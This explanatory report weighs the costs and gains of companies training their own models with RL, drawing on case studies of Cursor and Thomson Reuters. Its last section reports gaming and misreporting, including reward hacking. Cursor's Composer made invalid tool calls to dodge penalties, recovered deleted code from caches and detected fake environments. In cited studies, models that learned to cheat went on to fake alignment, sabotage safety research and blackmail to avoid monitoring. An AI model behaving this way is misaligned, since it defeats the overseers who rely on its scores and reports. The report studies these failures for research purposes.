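Researchers also disagree about what counts as a new ability. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model two ways to solve an arithmetic puzzle, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each suits a different kind of problem, and at first the model chose between them at random. RL taught it which one to use, and its accuracy on harder problems rose above 95%. Accuracy levelled off at about 50% or 60% in models with only one method, and RL never produced a new method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models did get better at longer chains of known steps. They count that as improving an old strategy, while Yuan and colleagues would call it a new skill.

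The distinction matters less for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of finishing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes a 20-step job about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it finishes more than one in three. The company then has an agent that can do a job it almost never finished before, even though none of the individual steps is new.

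In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude that RL expanded a search agent's abilities, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They tested the agent on 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, it solved 77 before RL and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. If RL had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing. After SFT on the same 200 training questions, the agent solved only 73. It solved nine questions after RL that it did not solve after SFT, and only one the other way round.

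Studies of models' internals also give mixed evidence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in RL and clearly present at the end. Both findings could be right, since the studies measured different things.

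### Models that improve under random rewards

Some surprising results in this dispute come from training with rewards that carried no information about the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
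| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding a model's answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. But Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to this Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so 65% of the time, although it had no way to run the code. It got 61% of the answers with code right, but only 28% of the others. After training with any reward except the one for correct answers, the model wrote code more often than before, and random rewards eventually raised the rate to over 90%. When correct answers were rewarded, it wrote code more often at first but eventually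 less often than before training, as its reasoning in words improved.

Shao and colleagues show that GRPO's clipping turns random rewards, which should otherwise cancel out on average, into a net push towards whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the results varied randomly between runs.

A prompt produced about half as much gain as training with correct answers. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by almost 22 points, so the benefit depended on the model.

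Memorisation is another possible explanation for the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews work suggesting that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But other researchers found gains from random rewards on non-Qwen models and calculated that the clipping effect was too small to matter, so the cause is still unsettled.

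The prompt can also affect the result when the reward is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the questions came with the usual instructions for solving a mathematics problem.

#### Controls for a claimed gain

Some gains come from testing the untrained model poorly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than the same models got in official or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a proper test. The usual fixes were simple, such as using the recommended sampling settings, allowing enough space for the answer, including a few examples of the format and using better software to find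 the answer in the reply.

Shao's and Chen's experiments show how large this effect can be. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 before training it, but Shao's team measured 49.4% and Chen's measured 64.5%. Chen's team accepted a correct answer in any box in the reply, and the teams' other settings also differed. The 15-point difference is larger than the 13 points Chen's model gained from GRPO.

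A company that claims a gain from RL should therefore give the untrained model correct settings and its best prompt, and grade both versions the same way. It should use test cases the model can't have seen in pre-training, which is easy for the retailer because its refund records are private. It should also repeat the training run with random rewards, or with a reward for format alone. If that produces most of the improvement, the model learned little from the expensive grader, and a prompt may be enough. Researchers who claim that a method works in general should test it on more than one family of models.

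### Missing skill or missing knowledge

RL is even more limited in teaching facts. Suppose the retailer opens a returns depot with the code 4417, and the agent has to put this code on a form. The model has never seen the code, so if it guesses four digits at random, it will need about 10,000 attempts on average to get the first success. In nearly every group of eight attempts, all eight will fail and give the model nothing to learn from. Each failed guess also rules out only one code. The retailer could instead state the code in one line of the prompt.

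RL can still help a model recall facts it already has. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct short answers to factual questions, with no reasoning allowed. They removed any test question about a fact in the training set, so the training couldn't have taught the answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% to 46%. On SimpleQA, whose questions are so obscure that the model started at about 5%, training made no real difference. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast when the model could reason first. It gained 27 points on the trivia set used for training and only 1.5 on SimpleQA.

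Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. RL fixed about 84% of the questions the model initially got wrong when the correct answer had appeared in at least 65 samples, about 52% when it had appeared in 9 to 16, and only 6–13% when it had never appeared. The model probably already contained some of the answers that never appeared but was extremely unlikely to give them.

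Running the model more often without RL was a poor substitute for training it. With 256 attempts, it usually produced the facts that RL had made easy to recall, but the company would still have to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Taking the most common of 32 answers helped little, because the right answer was often in the minority. So even when RL adds no new knowledge, it can make recall more reliable than repeated attempts do.

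When the model lacks a fact altogether, the company has to supply it. Short, stable facts such as the depot code can go in the system prompt. Retrieval or a database tool suits large collections and facts that change. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) notes that retrieval can fail when a model has partial knowledge, because the model may answer confidently and wrongly instead of searching. RL could help, since deciding when to search is a skill.

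Continued pre-training makes more sense when most requests need background in a whole field that the model lacks, such as the field's vocabulary and the way its documents refer to each other. It is less reliable for teaching individual facts. According to *From Memorization to Absorption*, a model trained on raw documents often memorises their content only shallowly and can't easily recall it or reason with it.

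The retailer can find out which problem it has by adding the relevant facts to the prompt of a failed case. If the agent then succeeds, it was missing information, and the retailer should find a way to supply it. If the agent still fails, the retailer can test the steps separately, as Qu did, by asking it to find the delivery date in one prompt and to calculate the deadline from a given date in another. An agent that can do each step but never completes the whole case needs some worked examples before RL has any successful attempts to reinforce.

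## What have organisations spent and gained by training their own models?

The retailer can get some idea from its tests of whether RL would fix its agent's mistakes, but not of whether the fix would be worth the money. Most companies that have published accounts of training their own models are large, and they usually combined RL with continued pre-training, new data or a different base model. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, often in product announcements.

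The Gradient Flow newsletter article *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* describes why companies give up on prompting a general model. Fixing one failure in the prompt causes another, costs grow with use, and the supplier may change the model, retire it, or start competing with its customer. In examples people described to its author, specialised models did 10 to 30 percentage points better on well-defined tasks. People tend to talk about projects that worked, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

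### Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Customers can run the agent on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, or on Cursor's own model, Composer. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made the second version. The team started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights, partly because Kimi predicted Cursor's own code well. The team continued pre-training on a large, mostly code dataset, added a short round of SFT, and then ran RL on realistic programming tasks.

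During RL, the model worked in Cursor's own harness, with the same tools as in the product and a copy of the company's live backend. The reward covered the code's correctness and style and how the model communicated, with penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Another penalty grew with the length of an attempt, steeply at first and then more slowly, so it discouraged wasted effort more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

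The company measures its models on CursorBench, which it builds from its engineers' real coding sessions. Cursor published these results for version 3.1 of the test in July 2026:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base model) | 31.9% | $0.87 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 64.3% | $4.37 |
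| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 63.8% | $7.59 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9% | $18.02 |

Composer 2.5 nearly matches Opus 4.8 at about a fourteenth of the cost, though Fable 5 does clearly better than both. The cost column uses list prices, so it leaves out what Cursor spent on training. Composer 2 is the same size as Kimi K2.5 and used about 50% more tokens per task, yet its listed cost is lower. At least part of that low cost must therefore come from Cursor's pricing rather than the training.

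The table also shows that a base model can quickly catch up with a custom-trained one. Within months of Composer 2's release, Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.7 Code scored slightly higher. A company that had waited would have got the same accuracy without any training, but at more than three times the cost per task.

Cursor then moved ahead again by training the same base model further. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the new version still started from Kimi K2.5 but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. The model found ways to cheat on some of these tasks, which the next section covers. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

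This was a much bigger project than the runs that training services usually sell. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter review, puts Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5. If both figures are right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's for Composer 2, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5.

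In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor by then, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and says that Composer 2.5 will stay on sale and that the company will release more models of that size. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a later model with a larger base and a longer RL run. Cursor's best model is no longer its cheap one, as Grok 4.7 averages $10.19 per task on a newer version of CursorBench.

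Private tests, like public ones, can leak into training data. The Grok 4.5 announcement also disclosed that an old copy of Cursor's codebase was accidentally included in the training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters sells legal, tax and news information. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Lorica (*What I learned from companies training their own models*, 2026) that the company first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models improved on the tasks the company had chosen but got worse at other things.

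In August 2026 the company launched Thomson, a model it had trained much more extensively. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Thomson*. They started from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B and first changed how it responds on politically contested subjects, producing an intermediate model called Snowdon. They then continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens, chosen from more than 19 trillion tokens of public and company text, and merged model weights to protect the model's general abilities. Next they used preference training, followed by RL, first on short questions and then on long research tasks. They left out a separate SFT stage because it tends to make models forget.

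Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on computing for the final training run of its Thomson model, which took three weeks. The whole project took two years and cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, computing and outside partners, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026). The final run was about 1% of that total. Most of the rest went on research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse, so a second version should be cheaper, but a company starting from nothing couldn't make a similar model for $450,000.

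Chen and colleagues' tests allow a comparison of the original model, the intermediate one and the finished one:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Harvey's legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
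| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

On average, Thomson came within a point of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 79.5. But two tests, on long documents and political neutrality, account for more than half of its improvement over Qwen, and without them the average gain falls from 5.5 points to 2.9. Nearly all the improvement on long documents had already appeared in Snowdon, before the model saw any of the legal text. Changing a model's political responses is unlikely to teach it to read long documents, so the original model may have had a problem with its settings or answer format. The 15-point gain on Harvey's tasks, which resemble law firm work, is better evidence that the training helped.

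The company's strongest claim is about accuracy. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) reports in *How we built Thomson* that sources supported 83% of the claims in Thomson's research reports, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading models. But Thomson searched the company's own legal databases, while the others searched the open web. When Chen and colleagues gave every model the same tools, Thomson's research reports scored only 1.6 points higher than the untrained Qwen's in law, and 3.7 points higher in both tax and journalism. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but much of the accuracy lead probably came from the databases, which the company could have connected to any model.

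Thomson handles 5 to 10% of the model usage in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, Hron told Lorica. It is mainly used to review large collections of contracts, for example before an acquisition. CoCounsel still uses Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models for other work. After spending $40 million, the company found its own model the better choice for only a small part of the product.

### C3 AI, Reddit and the missing failures

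C3 AI sells software for building business applications. Its programmers use a proprietary "Type System" that general models haven't learned because it doesn't appear in public training data. According to Lorica, a model given the relevant documents through retrieval had a pass rate of only 11% on the company's coding test. Adding agents and tools raised frontier models to about 60%, but each response took around two minutes. C3 AI then trained its own model, Narwhal, for coding, documentation and customer support.

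Those numbers gave C3 AI reason to want a faster model that already knew its system, but they aren't evidence that Narwhal scored above 60%. The only measured improvement, from 11% to 60%, came without training.

Reddit trained its moderation model with Nova Forge, an Amazon service that supplies partly trained models and runs the training hardware. The price was $100,000 a year, according to the headline of a CNBC report that Lorica links to. Reddit says the model misses fewer threats and does work that previously needed several models. The first benefit is hard to judge without error rates, but replacing several models with one could save maintenance work even if accuracy stayed the same.

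Companies have little reason to publicise projects they abandoned, so public cases make training look more reliable than it is. Thomson Reuters' early fine-tuning is the closest to a failure among these companies, and we know about it only because a successful project followed. Researchers report failures more often. In experiments described earlier, some GRPO runs and one attempt to alternate training with harness changes made the model worse.

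### How much of the gain came from reinforcement learning?

None of these companies' headline results isolates the effect of RL. Composer 2 beat its base model on CursorBench by 20 points, but that gain also reflects continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and a lot of training with Cursor's tools, which the base model had never used.

The measured gain also depends on testing conditions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming tasks, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor ran both in its own harness. Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own tests, so Cursor's training added either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on the baseline. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Composer 2 still scored 10.9 points above Moonshot's reported figure.

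The *Composer 2 Technical Report* does include one experiment on how the stages affect each other. The team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by the same SFT and RL run. The better a version predicted code before RL, the higher its reward afterwards. Continued pre-training made RL more effective, so the gain can't simply be divided between the two. This agrees with the finding in the previous section that RL needs some successful attempts to build on.

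Cursor also directly compared a prompt with RL for one small part of the job. In long sessions, the agent has to summarise its progress when its context window fills up. Cursor let the model write these summaries during RL and rewarded them according to the final result, instead of using a separate prompt to produce them. The RL-trained summaries consistently led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than the prompted ones. A good summary depends on what the agent will need later, which is hard to specify in a prompt but affects whether the attempt succeeds.

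Thomson's gains over Snowdon come from continued pre-training, preference training and RL together. Chen and colleagues found that preference training and RL were the least likely to damage the model's other abilities, provided that the preference data and training environments were good. This favours RL when a company wants to keep a model's general skills, but it gives little indication of how much RL improved the legal work.

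Some of the benefit of training comes from being able to use a smaller model. Chen and colleagues gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model the same kind of training, and its average on the legal tests rose from 72.7 to 75.2, compared with 73.3 for the untrained 397-billion-parameter model. The smaller model should be far cheaper to run, so a company could save money even if its accuracy only stayed the same. However, the company should also test the smaller model without training, because the two untrained models here were less than a point apart.

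### When does training pay for itself?

If training only makes each request cheaper, the company recovers its money after

requests needed = fixed cost / saving per request

Suppose the retailer would spend $200,000 on training. A request to the prompted model costs $0.020, and a request to the trained one would cost $0.004. The retailer then needs

$200,000 / ($0.020 − $0.004) = 12.5 million requests

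At a million requests a month, that takes just over a year. At 10,000 a month, it would take more than a century, so a company with that little traffic needs another reason to train its own model.

The number of requests needed to break even depends heavily on what counts as the fixed cost. At the same saving per request, Thomson's final run would need about 28 million requests to recover its cost, and the whole $40 million effort would need 2.5 billion. The risk of failure also raises the number. A $200,000 project with an even chance of producing nothing usable would need 25 million requests when it succeeds to break even on average.

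Training may save the retailer much more by improving decisions than by reducing computing costs. If a wrong refund costs $5 and training prevents one mistake in every hundred requests, it saves $0.05 per request, three times the saving on computing. Including this saving cuts the number of requests needed to break even to about 3 million. The retailer must measure the reduction in mistakes against its best prompt.

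#### If prompted models keep getting cheaper

The calculation above assumes that the prompted model will still cost $0.020 next year. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the retailer keeps moving its prompt to the cheapest model that does the job, its cost per request after t years would be

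c(t) = $0.020 × 13^(−t)

The trained model stops saving money when this reaches $0.004. That happens when 13^t = 5, so

t = ln 5 / ln 13 = 0.63 years, or about 7.5 months

During those months the saving shrinks from $0.016 per request to nothing. With steady traffic, its average is

$0.016 / ln 5 − $0.004 = $0.0059

Recovering $200,000 at that rate takes about 34 million requests, all within 7.5 months. That means about 4.5 million a month.

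| Requests per month | Prompted price stays the same | Prompted price falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Recovers the cost in 12.5 months | Saves only $45,000 in total |
| 4.5 million | Recovers the cost in 2.8 months | Recovers it in 7.5 months, just as the saving ends |
| 10 million | Recovers the cost in 5 to 6 weeks | Recovers it in 6 to 7 weeks |

Falling prices barely affect the busiest company, because it recovers its investment before prices drop much. The company with a million requests a month loses $155,000 on an investment that would be reasonable if prices stayed the same.

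The 34 million figure doesn't depend on how fast prices fall, but a slower fall gives the company longer to reach it. If prices fell threefold a year, the saving would last about 17.6 months, and 1.9 million requests a month would be enough.

Epoch AI's estimate may be too high for a particular job, because it describes the cost of a fixed benchmark score, and a model that matches an older one on a benchmark may still handle refunds worse. The retailer would also have to test each new model and perhaps rewrite its prompt. Still, the same arithmetic suggests how long Cursor's cost advantage might last. In July, the cheapest outside model to match Composer 2.5 on CursorBench cost $4.37 per task, about eight times Composer 2.5's $0.55. If the outside price fell 13-fold a year, it would reach $0.55 in about ten months.

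Delay is expensive for the same reason. Thomson's work took three months from its first experiments with the base model. If the retailer took that long, the prompted model's cost would have fallen to $0.0105 per request by launch, and the saving would last another 4.5 months. The retailer would need about 73 million requests in that time to break even, or 16 million a month.

#### Retraining, caching and speed

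The company can also repeat its training on a newer base model, so its own cost per request falls too. C3 AI has done this across five generations of its model. The tasks, the grader and the test environment carry over, but the company has to pay for a new training run. It may also need harder tasks, as Cursor did when its older ones became routine.

Suppose the retailer retrains after six months for $50,000, and both kinds of model have become 3.6 times cheaper by then. Retraining keeps the trained model ahead, but each new lead saves less money as prices fall. Here the saving per request shrinks from 1.6 cents to 0.44 cents. Even if prices then stopped falling, the second run would need 11 million requests to pay for itself, nearly as many as the original $200,000 project needed at the old prices.

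Prompt caching also reduces the saving from training. Many providers can store their processing of an unchanging part of the prompt and charge less to reuse it. The retailer could benefit because it sends the same refund policy with every request. If that policy accounts for $0.012 of the $0.020 cost per request and caching cuts that part by 90%, each request costs $0.0092. The saving from training then falls to $0.0052 per request, and the number of requests needed to break even rises from 12.5 million to 38 million. A company should therefore turn on caching before it calculates how much training would save.

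Faster responses can be a reason to train a model. A trained model can be faster because it is smaller, or because training has already given it information that an agent would have to look up. If C3 AI's two-minute responses keep a programmer waiting, the lost time may cost far more than the computing. For someone who earns $36 an hour and can't do anything else while waiting, saving 100 seconds is worth $1, more than 60 times the saving per request in the example.

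Customers seem willing to pay for speed. Cursor charges six times the standard price per token for a faster version of Composer 2.5 with the same intelligence, and makes that version the default. Its customers may therefore save less than the benchmark table suggests.

### Staff, graders and evaluation

Thomson's core team had about 30 scientists and engineers, some of whom joined when Thomson Reuters bought the startup Safe Sign Technologies in 2024. The company could also draw on thousands of its own experts. Kardos-Nyheim, who had run Safe Sign, writes that those experts and the company's archive were harder to obtain than computing power.

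The experts spent much of their time defining a good answer. Partner-level lawyers worked full-time for months writing rubrics for hard research questions. An answer might need fifteen components to be complete, but seem convincing with only nine. Other qualified lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing the better of two model answers for a particular client and jurisdiction. At an assumed $150 an hour, 3,000 hours of that work would cost as much as the final training run.

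Experts also disagree. Kardos-Nyheim cites an earlier study in which three legal experts scored the same answers on a ten-point scale and typically differed by almost two points. A model trained on such scores may learn a compromise that none of them would endorse. Thomson Reuters gave its annotators worked examples, tracked how often they agreed, and treated a drop in agreement as a sign that the instructions were unclear. The retailer could check its clerks' agreement in the same way.

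Cursor put more of its effort into simulated environments, because each attempt needs a separate virtual computer with its own copy of a program. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes clusters that can each manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. Cursor also had to build tests for behaviour that a correct-or-incorrect score doesn't measure, such as whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question.

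Checking for damage to a model's other abilities can cost less. To see whether Thomson was losing abilities it already had, Chen and colleagues repeatedly ran a small selection of public tests during training. They removed near-duplicates and kept only 10 to 15% of the questions so that they could check often. The retailer could run similar checks with a few hundred ordinary customer questions unrelated to refunds.

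The fixed cost in the break-even calculation should include only what training adds, such as the engineers who run it, the simulated order system, the computing and the extra tests for side effects. It should leave out the test cases and a reliable grader, because a company that optimises its prompt properly also needs them and may already have paid for them. Two engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $100,000 over three months, half of the retailer's example budget.

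### Can AI agents do the post-training?

If AI agents could do most of this work, the fixed cost would fall and smaller companies could afford to train their own models. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes a test of this ability. An agent gets a small base model and a fixed amount of computing, and has to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. The agent chooses the data and the training method without human help. Its overall score is the average across four base models and seven benchmarks.

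In the first published results, which used agents from around late 2025, the models that the best agent post-trained averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. But on function calling, where the model has to use software tools in exactly the right format, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Agents have become much more capable since then, so these scores probably understate what they can do now.

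The function-calling result is more relevant to custom training than the average because the agent had one narrow job with a clear score, as the retailer's agent would, while Google was building a model for every kind of user. But a high score on one benchmark doesn't show whether the model got worse at everything else, as happened in Thomson Reuters' early attempt.

Automating the whole research process is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early results on another Epoch AI test that AI can't yet automate AI research and development. A company that wants one custom model doesn't need AI to do all of that, because it can follow a known recipe.

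Cursor already uses agents to build training environments, one of the most laborious steps. For Grok 4.5, its engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. People still decided what counted as a solution, which is also the task Thomson Reuters most needed its lawyers for.

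If agents cut the retailer's fixed cost from $200,000 to $50,000, it would break even after about 3 million requests at constant prices, or 8.4 million if prompted models became 13 times cheaper each year. A shorter project would leave more time before the saving disappears. However, the same agents could also spend a day improving the prompt.

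## What goes wrong when the reward does not capture what was wanted?

RL only makes a model better at earning its reward. If the reward leaves out something the organisation cares about, or the grader makes mistakes, the model can score well without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose the retailer trains a second agent to answer support tickets. The retailer can't easily tell whether the agent has solved a customer's problem, so it gives a reward of 1 when the agent closes a ticket and the customer doesn't complain within a week, and 0 otherwise. The agent can handle a ticket in two ways:

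- It can work through the problem. This solves 70% of cases. The agent leaves the rest open and earns nothing for them.
- It can send a standard answer and close the ticket at once. This solves 40% of cases. A quarter of the other customers complain and the rest give up, so 85% of these tickets earn the reward.

If the agent closes a share s of its tickets early, then

measured reward = 0.70 + 0.15s

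problems solved = 0.70 − 0.30s

| Tickets closed early | Measured reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 55% |
| 100% | 85% | 40% |

At the start of training, the agent closes 10% of tickets early. These attempts score 0.135 above the overall average, and the careful ones score 0.015 below it. RL gives a high score the same credit whether it comes from good work, a lucky accident or a flaw in the grader, so early closing becomes more common until the agent closes nearly every ticket early. The retailer's measure rises from 71.5% to 85% while the agent solves far fewer problems.

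A grader's mistakes cause this problem when they favour something the model can learn to do more often. Other mistakes can be harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a grader that adds the same bonus to every attempt. The scores are all too high, but the best attempts still score highest, so training against them does no harm.

### A vague prompt and a flawed reward

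A prompt can also leave things out, but if the system prompt told the support agent only to close tickets quickly and avoid complaints, the agent probably wouldn't close many tickets it hadn't dealt with. It has learned from human writing what customer support is for, and it interprets the instruction accordingly. The agent still has that knowledge when RL begins, but the updates depend only on the score and can gradually override it.

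Flawed rewards can also override explicit instructions. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute described several ways of cheating to four open-weight models and told the models not to use them. They then trained the models on coding tasks where the cheats worked, and all four learned to cheat.

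Prompt optimisation can also exploit a flawed grader, because it keeps whichever prompt scores highest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser whose judge gave high marks for certain technical terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of those terms. According to Wahi, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

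*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared GEPA and RL on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, users asked whether a delusional belief was true, and the model earned its reward by agreeing with users who trusted AI and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones. Both methods produced models that cheated. GEPA's prompts usually described the cheat plainly, while the RL-trained models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the instructions to cheat from GEPA's prompts reduced cheating and improved performance on the real goal.

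This advantage may not apply to every kind of cheating. Biddulph and Carroll chose cheats that a model can carry out without reasoning in writing, which makes written reasoning less informative. They also told the model that edited the prompts exactly which cheat to remove. In most experiments, they had to instruct the optimiser to look for cheats, because the frontier models they used seemed to avoid suggesting them. That tendency gives prompt optimisation some protection, although it evidently didn't stop the optimiser that stuffed its explanations with keywords.

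### How Composer exploited its rewards

Cursor trains Composer partly on live use. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects users' reactions, converts them to rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this cycle and two ways Composer exploited the rewards.

In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it.

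Training can encourage an action it never rewarded. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds on a hard task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of the model's possible actions add up to one, the other actions become more likely, including the broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

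The second exploit was harder to separate from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't penalise asking too often, and the share of replies with edits began to fall sharply. The company noticed the fall through routine monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

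Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when the work is bad. That helps only if their dissatisfaction affects the reward. In the support example, most of the customers the agent fails give up without complaining.

Composer 2.5 also found shortcuts in simulated tasks that required it to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out the cache's format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. The tests couldn't distinguish a feature the model had worked out from one it had recovered. Cursor found these cases with AI agents that monitor training, but doesn't describe the repairs.

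Some unwanted habits are less obviously cheating. While training Composer 2, the team saw the model begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stop using tools other than the command line. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says the team sometimes added new rewards during the run to correct such habits. The model may also behave differently in training than in the product. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect when an environment is fake, and tries tricks there to earn more reward.

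### Can cheating on one task spread?

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). As Golechha and colleagues describe it, Anthropic taught models about several cheats through extra training documents or hints in the system prompt. It then ran RL on coding tasks where the cheats worked, taken from its own production training, and gave the models unrelated tests of their behaviour.

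The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other tests, including by sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share their developers' aims (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). Three remedies worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, using a wider range of situations in safety training, and telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable.

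The last remedy, called inoculation prompting, gives the model permission to cheat during training, and the model does still learn to cheat. But it may have learned from its pre-training text to associate cheating with bad intentions, so rewarding a cheat that nobody permitted may also strengthen those intentions. Permission may prevent this because cheating then counts as following instructions.

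Jose and Stastny reproduced both the spread of misbehavior and the remedy with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem. They also became more willing to deceive users, blackmail someone to avoid monitoring or frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated just as readily, but they scored about the same on tests of these other behaviors as models that had never learned to cheat.

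The permission had to be in the prompt during RL. Jose and Stastny also trained the model before RL on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers then favored cheating, even when challenged, but after RL it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. A company therefore can't predict the effects of rewarding a cheat from the model's answers to questions about cheating.

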